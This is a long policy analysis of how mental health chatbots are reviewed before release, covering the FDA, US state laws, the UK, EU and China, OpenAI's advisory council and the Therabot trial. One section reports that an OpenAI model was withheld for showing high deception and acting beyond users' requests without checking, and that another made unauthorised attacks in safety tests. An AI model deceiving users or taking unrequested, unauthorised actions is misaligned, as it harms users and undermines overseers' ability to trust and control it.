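The first therapy chatbot built on a language model would probably take the De Novo route, because it has no close predecessor. The FDA makes the decision. It can consult a committee of outside experts, but it does not have to do so or follow their advice. Like a release board's approval, the FDA's is binding and comes before release, but the FDA does not have to include an ethicist, a lawyer or a lay person in the decision.

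By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition. Generative AI, which includes language models, produces new text, images or sound. The FDA had also authorised fewer than twenty other digital mental health devices. Most were available only on prescription, and each was for a specific condition, such as insomnia.

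### The FDA's hypothetical chatbot

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how it should judge mental health chatbots. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, so it left out the general-purpose models that most people use for support.

The FDA gave the committee a hypothetical case. A patient with major depressive disorder is often tearful and under growing stress. The patient has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try software. A doctor prescribes a language-model chatbot that imitates a conversation with a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home. The chatbot is for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy.

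The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that members agreed a prescription chatbot could shorten waiting times and might identify earlier which patients need more care. They also worried that it would miss signs of danger, give unsafe advice or encourage overuse. A biased chatbot could repeat the same mistake with everyone who uses it, rather than with the few dozen patients a biased therapist affects.

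Their advice on evidence was fairly demanding:

- A trial should compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list. People on a waiting list get nothing, so almost any attention may look effective by comparison.
- It should exclude as few people as possible, so that the participants resemble the patients who will use the product.
- It should measure how well people function in daily life as well as their scores on the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question test for depression.
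- It should count how often the chatbot fails to notice that a user is in danger.
- Testing should proceed in steps and begin under a clinician's oversight.

After release, members wanted the maker to watch for declining performance and excessive use, and to give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm. They also wanted to stop the product from gradually spreading to uses that nobody had reviewed. (How a plan approved in advance could cover later software updates is a matter for a later section.)

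The FDA then presented three variations that removed the safeguards one at a time. In the first, people who already had a diagnosis could buy the chatbot without a prescription. Members said the FDA could consider this only for mild depression, with a reliable check that the buyer had been diagnosed and evidence as strong as for supervised use. In the second, the chatbot would itself diagnose depression in people who had never seen a doctor. The committee considered this substantially riskier because diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses and detecting suicidal thoughts, and members did not think current AI could do either reliably. They considered the third variation, a chatbot that diagnosed and treated several conditions related to sadness, the riskiest.

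This third product is the closest to what people already use. Someone who feels low and opens a general-purpose chatbot often has no diagnosis, no clinician involved and no particular condition in mind to discuss. The committee wanted a very high standard of evidence for a medical device that worked this way, but a general-purpose model that makes no medical claims can do much the same without any review.

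The last question was about children and adolescents, whom the FDA defined here as people aged 21 or younger. Members wanted much stronger evidence for this group, including large trials involving specialists in children's mental health, continuous clinician oversight and strict limits on use. They were strongly uncomfortable with any version available to young people without a prescription. Some also worried about fairness, because children in poorly served areas might get a bot while others got a clinician.

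### What the speakers disagreed about

Much of the meeting's public session was about where to draw the line between wellness and medicine. Hull, a psychologist speaking for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, argued that generative AI wellness products can remain low-risk under existing guidance and do not need heavy new rules. When Torous asked how the company separated wellness from medical use, Hull cited repeated disclosures that Ash cannot diagnose and that people should use it alongside professional care.

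Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research organisation, considered the distinction itself flawed. She argued that the categories overlap and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her argument is hard to answer, because a maker labels its product before anyone uses it, and the label doesn't change when a user's condition changes in the middle of a conversation.

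Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth developed an experimental therapy chatbot called Therabot, warned against making the rules too rigid. He asked the FDA not to require separate approval for each diagnosis or restrict products to prescription use, partly because so many people already use unregulated language models. If carefully made products are hard to get, people will use unregulated ones instead. The same objection applies to a release board, especially one with authority only over purpose-built chatbots.

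Michael Abrams of Public Citizen warned that once the FDA has authorised an autonomous device, the company may defend itself by pointing to that authorisation, and people harmed by the device could find it harder to get redress. A law that created a release board would need to state whether the board's approval counts as a defence in court.

Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, made the proposal closest to a release board. She suggested modelling oversight on how clinicians are credentialed. Reviewers would assess the development team and read transcripts or simulated conversations, perhaps through a licensing scheme run by professional organisations, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Unlike an IRB, which relies on the maker's description, these reviewers would see how the chatbot behaves.

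By July 2026 the FDA had still not turned this advice into clear rules. That month the National Law Review described the agency's guidance as still evolving and lacking definitive commentary on generative AI. It also described a White House framework of March 2026 that favours lighter regulation and proposes that Congress override many state AI laws, while leaving states free to enforce their general laws protecting children. Most of the new American rules have come from state laws.

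### States that ban AI therapy without a professional

American states license therapists, and several have used that power to restrict chatbots. Illinois and Nevada did so in 2025, and five more states followed in 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) names all seven as Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Their laws are quite different, although the title calls them all bans.

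Illinois has the strictest law, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. It forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, even under their supervision. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with some conditions, keeping records. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

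The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. "Improve" could cover an app that promises better moods, even one the FDA would regard as a wellness product. But the act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so a company's choice of words matters in Illinois too.

The act has no exemption for research or for products that the FDA has authorised. A bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly, HB 5003, would exempt clinical research at academic medical centres, under conditions that resemble a specification for a chatbot ethics committee. An IRB would have to approve the protocol and review it at least once a year. The IRB would also need expertise in, or access to advice on, mental health research, AI and research ethics, a combination that federal rules do not require. Researchers would have to test the AI for safety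 before any participant used it and monitor it in real time for crises, and they could use it only alongside the services of licensed professionals.

The bill also explicitly separates trials from release. It exempts research whose main purpose is general knowledge, but not services that exist mainly to earn revenue or that the centre markets outside the research. ATA Action, a telehealth advocacy group, objected in its *IL HB 5003 Comment Letter* (2026) that patients could use a product during development but would lose access once it had met the higher standard of FDA clearance. The group wanted FDA-cleared products to be exempt as well.

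The objection is fair, because lawmakers who trust an IRB to let patients try an unproven chatbot need a reason to distrust the federal agency that has examined the results. The bill has made little progress. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5003* (2026), the hearing scheduled for 27 March 2026 did not take place, and the House sent the bill back to the Rules Committee the same day.

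The Rhode Island General Assembly avoided this problem in its *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026), which likewise reserves therapy for licensed professionals but exempts both FDA-cleared tools and research that a healthcare facility's IRB has approved. The act is also less strict about supervised use. A professional may let a chatbot talk to a patient with whom they have an established relationship, but must keep reasonable oversight of how the patient uses it.

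That professional is not responsible for the parts of the system that the vendor controls, including the algorithms and outputs. This is reasonable, since a therapist cannot inspect a language model. But it means that if the FDA has not reviewed a tool, the law makes nobody responsible for examining its design before patients use it. *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026), a summary by the law firm Nixon Peabody, adds that the act does not define adequate monitoring when patients use AI on their own initiative. The act took effect on 22 June 2026.

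Vermont's law gives ethics committees the most direct role. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which the governor signed on 17 June, a company may offer mental health services to the public only if a mental health professional provides them or if they are part of a study approved by an IRB or "privacy board". Professionals may use AI tools if they review and approve the services, and these tools include FDA-authorised products that a professional prescribes or recommends. VTDigger's *What's AI's place in mental health care* (2026) reports that the state senators who backed the law mainly wanted to prohibit "independent AI therapy bots".

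In Vermont, an IRB's approval can make it legal to offer a chatbot that would otherwise be illegal. But the act refers to a federal privacy regulation about when researchers may use health records without patients' permission. That regulation requires a privacy board to have members who can judge a study's effect on people's privacy, but not anyone who can judge whether a chatbot is safe for a suicidal user. Under a literal reading of the act, approval from a board that had considered only privacy would be enough, although other federal rules might still require a full IRB review.

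Vermont also has stronger enforcement than Rhode Island. A violation counts as a breach of Vermont's consumer protection law, so the attorney general can act and individuals can sue. Rhode Island's act sets penalties only for breaches of confidentiality, and otherwise lets a state agency investigate.

Maine and Colorado passed similar restrictions in 2026. According to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), Maine's governor signed a law on 13 April that allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy, with or without AI. Colorado's law took effect on 12 August.

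None of these states set up a body to examine chatbots. Their laws mostly rely on a clinician who decides about one patient at a time, usually without seeing the company's test results. A release board would decide about the product for all users. Clinicians and a board could work together, but a clinician's licence is not evidence that a particular chatbot is safe.

### States that limit what a chatbot can claim

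Other laws focus on deception. Tennessee and Idaho prohibit chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Ruder lists Tennessee among the states with bans, but this kind of rule is narrower than Illinois's because a company can comply by changing what the chatbot says about itself without changing the advice it gives.

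Nebraska enacted a similar law, the Conversational AI Safety Act, on 14 April 2026. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that it requires conversational AI services to tell users they are not talking to a human, and prohibits the services from claiming that their purpose is to provide professional mental health care.

Nevada belongs partly in this group and partly with Illinois. According to a summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, Nevada's 2025 law bars AI systems from providing mental or behavioural healthcare or claiming that they can. Human providers may use AI only for administrative work and must check its output. Fines can reach $15,000.

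Limits on claims address a real harm, since people may trust a chatbot more if they think it has a licence. But when a company stops calling its product a therapist, the product moves further from the FDA's definition of a device, so a law against false claims may make it easier for the product to avoid medical review.

### Utah's bargain

Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots, but the chatbot must clearly disclose that it is AI. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* (2025) also bars the company from using what people type to choose which advertisements to show them, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) puts the maximum administrative fine at $2,500 per violation.

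The more original part is an incentive for companies to write a safety policy, follow it and file it with the state. A company that does so gains an affirmative defence against accusations of practising therapy without a licence, which means it can defeat the accusation by proving that it met these conditions. MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* describes this as a deal, and notes that the company does not have to publish the policy.

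For the company to get this protection, its policy must ensure that licensed mental health therapists help develop and review the chatbot. The policy must also provide for testing before release and regularly afterwards, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. Therapist involvement and testing are two of the main things a release board would want.

But the policy is optional, and filing it does not amount to approval. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the company files its name and address, the chatbot's name, the written policy and a fee. It may choose to file later revisions. The company can select and pay the therapists who review the chatbot, and the law gives them no power to stop its release.

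Utah's approach still has an advantage over a ban because it gives a small company a reason to involve clinicians early and write down how it will handle a crisis, and it leaves the product available to people who have nothing else. But a poor policy may come to light only after someone has been harmed and the company has to rely on that policy in court.

### The UK and the European Union

British law also classifies a chatbot by its maker's stated purpose. A chatbot with a medical purpose is a medical device and must meet the device rules before sale. For the lowest-risk class, the maker can declare that the product complies. For higher classes, the product needs a certificate from an approved body, an independent organisation that the MHRA has authorised to assess devices. Chatbots without a medical purpose need no such approval.

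On 23 November 2026 the MHRA launched the AI in Mental Health Airlock with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the National Health Service. The Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies use real products to work out how rules should apply. Clinicians and people with experience of mental illness will take part, a broader mix than in many formal reviews. The Wellcome foundation funds the wider programme.

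Companies apply to join the Airlock voluntarily, and it does not approve anything. The MHRA says the aim is "practical learning" that will clarify what evidence regulators should ask for. NICE has deliberately kept its part of the work separate from its live evaluations. The MHRA also advises people choosing a digital mental health product to check the claims made for it, who it is for and what evidence supports it. This advice is sensible, but following it means that a person who may be in distress has to do some of a reviewer's work.

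The EU's Medical Device Regulation determines a product's intended purpose from the maker's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. Makers can certify most devices in the lowest risk class themselves. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into a higher class, so a chatbot that assesses people's depression and guides their treatment would probably need a certificate from a notified body before sale. Notified bodies are independent organisations that assess products for a fee and must have staff with clinical expertise. The maker chooses which one to use, which creates the same temptation as a market in independent IRBs, although national authorities supervise notified bodies.

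The EU's AI Act adds further requirements, such as risk management and human oversight, for AI it classes as high-risk. This includes AI that is, or is part of, a device that needs assessment by a notified body. As adopted in 2024, the act was to apply these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as 2 August 2028. A month later it proposed changes to device law under which the requirements would largely no longer apply directly to medical devices.

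Two other parts of the act cover wellness chatbots too, but neither requires a company to get permission before launch. Since 2 February 2025 the act has prohibited AI that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or social situation to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since 2 August 2026 chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

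### China's committees and registers

China comes closest to compulsory committee review, because its rules on science and technology ethics apply to companies as well as universities and are not limited to medicine. The AI measures of April 2026 build on general rules that took effect in December 2023. Those rules require a committee to have at least seven members, including experts in the relevant technology, ethics and law and at least one person from outside the institution. An activity that needs review may not begin until two-thirds of the members present approve it. The Common Rule requires only five members and a simple majority.

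On paper, a Chinese company could need approval from ethicists and lawyers before building a chatbot that affects people's emotions. But the rules govern "science and technology activities", which seems to mean research and development rather than sale. A committee that approves a chatbot's development may therefore never have to decide whether the finished version is fit for the public. The rules separate trial from release even though they were not designed around clinical trials.

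The other weakness is that the committee lacks independence. The company usually sets it up, and one outside member out of seven cannot block a decision. The outside expert review of high-risk cases is the part of the system most like a release board, but the authorities can waive it where other AI rules apply.

Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice, the developer of a public-facing language model must register it with the authorities before launch. The requirement applies to general-purpose models, which mostly fall outside the FDA's device rules. But officials run the process and focus largely on security and prohibited content. The process does not require a group of clinicians and ethicists to assess whether the model helps or harms people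 with depression.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft would require providers to have a human take over the conversation if a user explicitly spoke of suicide or self-harm, and to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Children would need a guardian's consent to use AI for emotional companionship. The draft deals with psychological harm more directly than the registration rules do, but providers would still carry out the security assessment themselves when they launched a service, and send the report to the provincial regulator.

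The table compares these systems on the points that matter most for a release board.

| System | Who decides | Disciplines that must take part | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ethics review | IRB | A scientist and a non-scientist; the board must also know the relevant law | No, only before a trial |
| US medical device | FDA | No fixed mix; outside advisers are optional | Yes, unless the device is exempt or under enforcement discretion |
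| US wellness product | The company | None | No |
| Illinois | No product reviewer; a licensed professional must conduct therapy | Mental health profession | No route for a chatbot that conducts therapy |
| Rhode Island | A licensed professional, unless the FDA has cleared the tool or an IRB has approved the research | Mental health profession, outside the exemptions | Not of the product, if a professional oversees its use |
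| Vermont | A mental health professional, or an IRB or privacy board for a study | Mental health profession, or the board's own mix | Not of the product, if a professional approves the services |
| Tennessee, Idaho, Nebraska | The company, within limits on its claims | None | No |
| Nevada | No product reviewer; the law forbids AI to provide care | None | No route for a chatbot that provides care |
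| Utah | The company | Licensed therapists, if it wants the legal defence | No; it files a policy |
| UK medical device | The maker for the lowest class, otherwise an approved body | Depends on the device | Certificate needed for higher classes |
| EU medical device | The maker for most lowest-class devices, otherwise a notified body | Clinical expertise within the notified body | Certificate needed for higher classes |
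| China, ethics review | The institution's committee, with outside experts for high-risk cases | AI technology, its application, ethics and law | Before development; not clearly before release |
| China, generative AI register | Internet regulators | None specified | Yes, in practice, for public-facing models |

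## What happens when a company's expert panel can only advise?

Where no regulator has to approve a chatbot, the company that makes it decides whether to release it. Some companies consult a panel of outside experts. The panel may include many of the people who would sit on a release board, but the company can reject its advice. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set up such a panel in 2025 and soon disagreed with it about erotica.

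### OpenAI's expert council

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI announced a council whose members would advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). They would meet regularly to discuss matters such as how a chatbot should behave in sensitive situations. OpenAI would still have the final say, writing in the announcement, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

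The council had eight members. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists their fields as psychology, psychiatry, human-computer interaction, developmental science and clinical practice. Several study how technology affects young people, and one is a former paediatrician who went on to run a health foundation. The published biographies identify no member as a lawyer or professional ethicist, and the council had no lay member. It also had no suicide prevention expert, as Ars Technica's *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* noted.

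The members were not hostile to emotional support from a machine. One of them, Munmun De Choudhury, told Ars Technica that a bond with a machine could be better than none for people without human connection.

OpenAI had already consulted many of the members informally about parental controls. By its own account, they helped it decide which controls to build first, how to notify parents when their teenager is in distress, and what tone those messages should take. This advice was useful, but it concerned how to carry out a decision OpenAI had already made.

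### The dispute over "adult mode"

A few hours after OpenAI introduced the council, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. The post surprised his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting.

Altman defended the plan as a matter of adult freedom. He wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its approach to age limits on films (Fortune, 2025). He said ChatGPT would still refuse content that harms others and would respond appropriately to users in a mental health crisis. The Journal reported that he also expected erotica to increase growth and revenue.

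OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. All eight members opposed it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which also draws on the Journal. They warned that erotic conversations could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to access them. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company reportedly told the council it planned to go ahead anyway.

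Data on OpenAI's age checks supported the warning about children. The company planned to estimate users' ages with software that at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. Around 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate could have given about 12 million of them access. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

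Some of OpenAI's own staff also raised the risks of compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and users neglecting real relationships. OpenAI dismissed its head of product policy soon after she raised concerns about the plan, according to TechRadar. The company says it dismissed her because of an allegation of discrimination, not because of her objections. She calls the allegation "absolutely false".

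OpenAI had first promised the feature for December 2025 and then for the first quarter of 2026. At the start of March it postponed the launch again, saying that it wanted to concentrate on other products but still intended to release adult mode. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists several reasons:

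- Engineers struggled to make models that had learned to avoid sexual content produce it reliably. When they trained models on sexual material, the models also described illegal acts, which proved hard to filter out.
- Some employees could not see how the feature served OpenAI's mission.
- Some investors thought it endangered the company's reputation for "relatively small upside".
- At least eight lawsuits already alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

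Investors were also alarmed when Grok, a chatbot made by the competitor xAI, generated illegal sexual images of children, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*.

OpenAI said it would wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do about ChatGPT's adult mode. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* also reports that the company had discussed abandoning the feature. In early September 2026 it still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

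### How much difference did the advice make?

The council got the result it wanted, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much its objections contributed. The members objected in January, and the company kept working on the feature. By the time it stopped, the engineers had run into serious technical problems and investors had lost enthusiasm, and either might have been enough to end the work.

The case is therefore weak evidence either that advice works or that ignoring it causes harm, because OpenAI never released the feature. It does show that unanimous opposition from a company's chosen experts was not enough to stop the project. A council with a veto would have ended it in January out of concern for users' welfare. Investors who object to a product because it will earn too little may stop objecting if it starts to look profitable.

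The council may also have had an indirect effect. The Journal reported on the January meeting in March, after the postponement but before the company decided to shelve the plan, and the report gave critics inside and outside the company an expert opinion to cite. Any such effect, however, depended on a newspaper finding out about the advice.

Altman's point about adult freedom also deserves an answer. Erotica is legal for adults in many countries, and eight researchers with a veto could have denied it to every adult who uses ChatGPT. Enforcing its members' taste would be a poor use of a release board. However, the council's reported objections were about dependence and children's access, which its members study. A law could limit a board's vetoes to grounds like these.

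By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six of the original eight members. Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski were missing. Times of AI had described Johansen as the founder of Stanford's Digital Mental Health Clinic, and in August, OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) identified her as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. The page did not explain the absence of Przybylski, an Oxford psychologist. The Oxford Internet Institute's undated *Programme on Adolescent Well-Being in the Digital Age* still describes him as a member and says he also sits on a Google panel and donates any profits to charity.

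Johansen may well have more influence over ChatGPT as an employee than she had as an adviser. But advisers who can take jobs at the company they advise may have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if none of them ever acts on that reason. A release board could reduce this problem by barring members from working for the companies they review until some time after they leave the board.

### Stanford's review of AI research

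In 2020, Stanford University began requiring some AI researchers to complete an Ethics and Society Review (ESR) before they could receive a grant, which made the review harder to ignore than a panel's advice. In *ESR* (2021), Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues describe the first year of the scheme, which they designed and ran.

The ESR covers the long-range effects on society that the Common Rule tells IRBs to leave aside. Researchers who apply for a grant from a large AI institute at the university must describe the harm their project could do to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They must also explain how they will reduce that harm. (Early applicants tended to argue that the harm was unlikely, so the organisers made the second part compulsory.)

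The institute first decides which proposals it wants to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each one, including someone from the project's broad field and someone with a different perspective. The panel has included philosophers, historians, computer scientists and medical researchers. It meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and may ask for a written response, sometimes more than once. The institute releases the money only when the process is complete.

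Even so, the panel does not have a veto. Researchers must go through its review, and it can recommend that the institute refuse a grant, but the institute insisted on keeping the final decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked for further responses on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. On 26 of the 35 small proposals, panel members raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

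One of the large projects was to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would focus on those who were easiest to keep, at the expense of poorer students who were more likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room, test them with diverse groups, and consult experts on educational equity. A release board could ask the maker of a support chatbot a similar question about engagement, because the chatbot's most engaged users may not be the ones who benefit most.

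Another team wanted to measure workers' stress with sensors and acknowledged that employers or repressive governments could use the technology for surveillance. The panel asked which design features would reduce that risk. The researchers explained how they would protect the data but not what would happen once somebody turned the work into a product. They promised to discuss privacy in all their papers, and the panel accepted this. A review tied to a research grant can do little about a company that later sells a product based on the research.

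Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small projects and received 23 replies. Of these, 58% said the ESR had influenced the design of their project, including 67% of those the panel had asked for a further response. All respondents were willing to submit to the ESR again, although 37% of those who had passed without further questions would do so only if they had to.

The survey is encouraging, but 58% of 23 replies is only about 13 people, and they were judging their own work. It had no comparison group, and some researchers had chosen to apply partly because of the review. Interviews by people outside the ESR give a better idea of what "influenced" meant. Of 16 grantees, four could name a concrete change to their project, and six expected changes later. One engineer's team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Another researcher could not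 act on the panel's comments because the data had already been collected.

The interviews also offer some support for the argument that review works through deterrence. An engineer said the team had spent two hours thinking of bad ways to use its own technology because it knew a panel would read the statement. The prospect of embarrassment in front of colleagues was enough to prompt this.

### Review boards inside companies

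A company could copy Stanford's approach by holding back something a project needs. Bernstein and colleagues suggest, for example, that companies might tie review to the allocation of staff. A company building a chatbot might similarly hold back the computing power needed to run it for the public.

Microsoft Research has had an ethics review programme since 2013, and the ESR borrowed from it. The programme considers effects on communities and societies as well as individuals, which Bernstein and colleagues call unfortunately rare. Google DeepMind also has an internal committee, and some of its papers on experiments with people report the committee's approval. Both programmes review research, so a company that reviews a study of its chatbot this way still has to decide separately whether to release the chatbot.

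In *Human Participants in AI Research* (2023), Kevin McKee of Google DeepMind explains why research inside companies needs particular care. A task may serve a company's commercial goals without being in the participants' interests, and companies have far more money and legal help than the people they study. Some companies also ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements, which may frighten them out of reporting a problem even when the agreement allows it.

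McKee used a language model to check papers from two leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Among the papers that had collected new data from people, only about 26% reported independent ethical review (54% at one conference and 10% at the other). Some of the remaining studies may have had an unreported review, but reporting one is standard in psychology.

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns, is a clearer example of a company overruling its experts. It set up an AI ethics board in 2018, and in 2019 it accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition in police body cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced it would develop such drones to stop attacks in schools. Nine members resigned and explained why in a public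 statement, and Axon paused the project.

Axon's board affected the project only when members resigned publicly. Members can use this threat only once, and carrying it out leaves the company without its most critical advisers. Resignation works best when the members are well known and free to explain why they left, so a confidentiality clause could remove most of its effect.

### Who decided to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra?

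Companies sometimes stop a release themselves. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

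Jain explained the decision, but it is not clear from the coverage who made it. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) calls it a "seemingly unilateral" decision by the company and does not name a person or committee.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business, was one body with the authority to make it. The foundation says the committee oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. The company said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. The committee's oversight was also part of the agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025. On paper, the committee therefore has a power that OpenAI's well-being council lacks.

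Jackson gives OpenAI credit for scrapping the model but thinks no private company should make this decision. Having the best model brings in money, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to a competitor. Other companies might be less careful. He wants governments to assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

OpenAI had also set the standard that the model failed to meet. Jackson notes that on the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. In simulations, Astra had made unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The public had to trust OpenAI's judgement that Astra was acceptable and the next model was not.

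None of the published reasons for scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra concerned emotional support. A committee that is good at detecting deception or security risks may know little about how a lonely teenager becomes dependent on a chatbot. At OpenAI, the experts on that subject sit on the council that can only advise.

### What gives a panel power

These bodies differ most in who chooses their members, who can stop a project and how much the public finds out.

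| Body | Who chooses the members | Who can stop the project | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert council | OpenAI | OpenAI | Its members and remit; the press reported its opposition to adult mode |
| Axon's ethics board (2018 to 2022) | Axon | Axon | Some of its advice, and the reasons for the resignations |
| Stanford's ESR | The faculty who run it | The institute that funds the research | Overall results and a few anonymous examples |
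| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | The Foundation's board | The committee can delay a release | Its members and general role |
| University IRB | The university | The IRB, whose refusal officials cannot overturn | Usually little beyond a statement of approval in a published paper |

The table suggests that independence and power do not always go together. A university chooses the members of its IRB and pays for its work, yet a rule from outside the university prevents it from overturning the IRB's refusal. A company could promise its own panel the same protection, but it could withdraw the promise when a decision became expensive.

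Payment is harder to compare because OpenAI's announcement does not mention whether it pays the council's members. Paid members could still give useful advice, and expecting busy clinicians to work for free would limit who could take part. But the company can end the arrangement whenever it likes, which it could not do with a board set up by law.

OpenAI's users learned about the January meeting from a newspaper two months later. The easiest change would be for a company to agree to publish its panel's advice, along with its own reply, before a launch. The company would still make the final decision, but if it rejected a unanimous warning, it would have to explain why in public.

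### Why companies keep the final decision

OpenAI's stated reason is accountability. In an earlier announcement, it wrote that the council would advise on products, research and policy but that the company "remains accountable for the choices we make". This makes some sense, because if ChatGPT harms someone, the family will sue OpenAI, not an adviser who attends a few meetings a year. Advisers with a veto could block a product without facing the consequences of a mistake, including withholding something useful.

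A company can be accountable for a product without being the only one to decide on its release. A drug company, for example, needs the FDA's permission to sell a new drug and usually remains responsible for what it sells. Lawsuits also hold a company accountable only after the harm, and the injured person has to prove that the product caused it, which is difficult when that person was already unwell.

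A company can also argue that outside approval would slow it down. Its staff know the product and can meet at short notice, while outside experts have other jobs and may need weeks to understand a new model. Neither competitors nor users who needed a safety improvement would wait for the review.

Delay is a drawback of review, but adult mode is a poor example of it. OpenAI postponed the feature repeatedly for its own reasons, and the council had given its opinion by January. Even a review as long as a typical IRB's would have fitted into the five months between Altman's announcement and the decision to shelve the plan.

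## What evidence could a board demand before approving a mental health chatbot?

A release board would have to judge whether a chatbot helps people and how often it harms them. The maker could submit trial results, expert reviews of the chatbot's conversations, and automated tests in which software simulates a patient. Trials are the best way to find out whether users get better. Reviews and tests show how the chatbot behaves, including in situations too dangerous to set up with real patients. But no realistic amount of this evidence can show, before release, that serious harm is rare enough for a product with millions of users.

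### The Therabot trial

Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth tested its experimental chatbot, Therabot, in a trial of 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team recruited participants through advertisements on Meta's platforms, then randomly gave 106 the chatbot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. Users sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours on the app.

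Depression eased in both groups, including among people who were only waiting. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an appraisal of the paper, gives the average changes on the PHQ-9, a depression test scored from 0 to 27.

| Average fall in PHQ-9 score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
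| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that users' depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average. Judging by the improvement among people on the waiting list, about half of that reduction would have happened anyway. A fall of five points or more counts as meaningful for a patient. The average user's score fell by at least that much, but the difference between the groups was only 3.5 points. That is still a useful result for people who would otherwise get no help.

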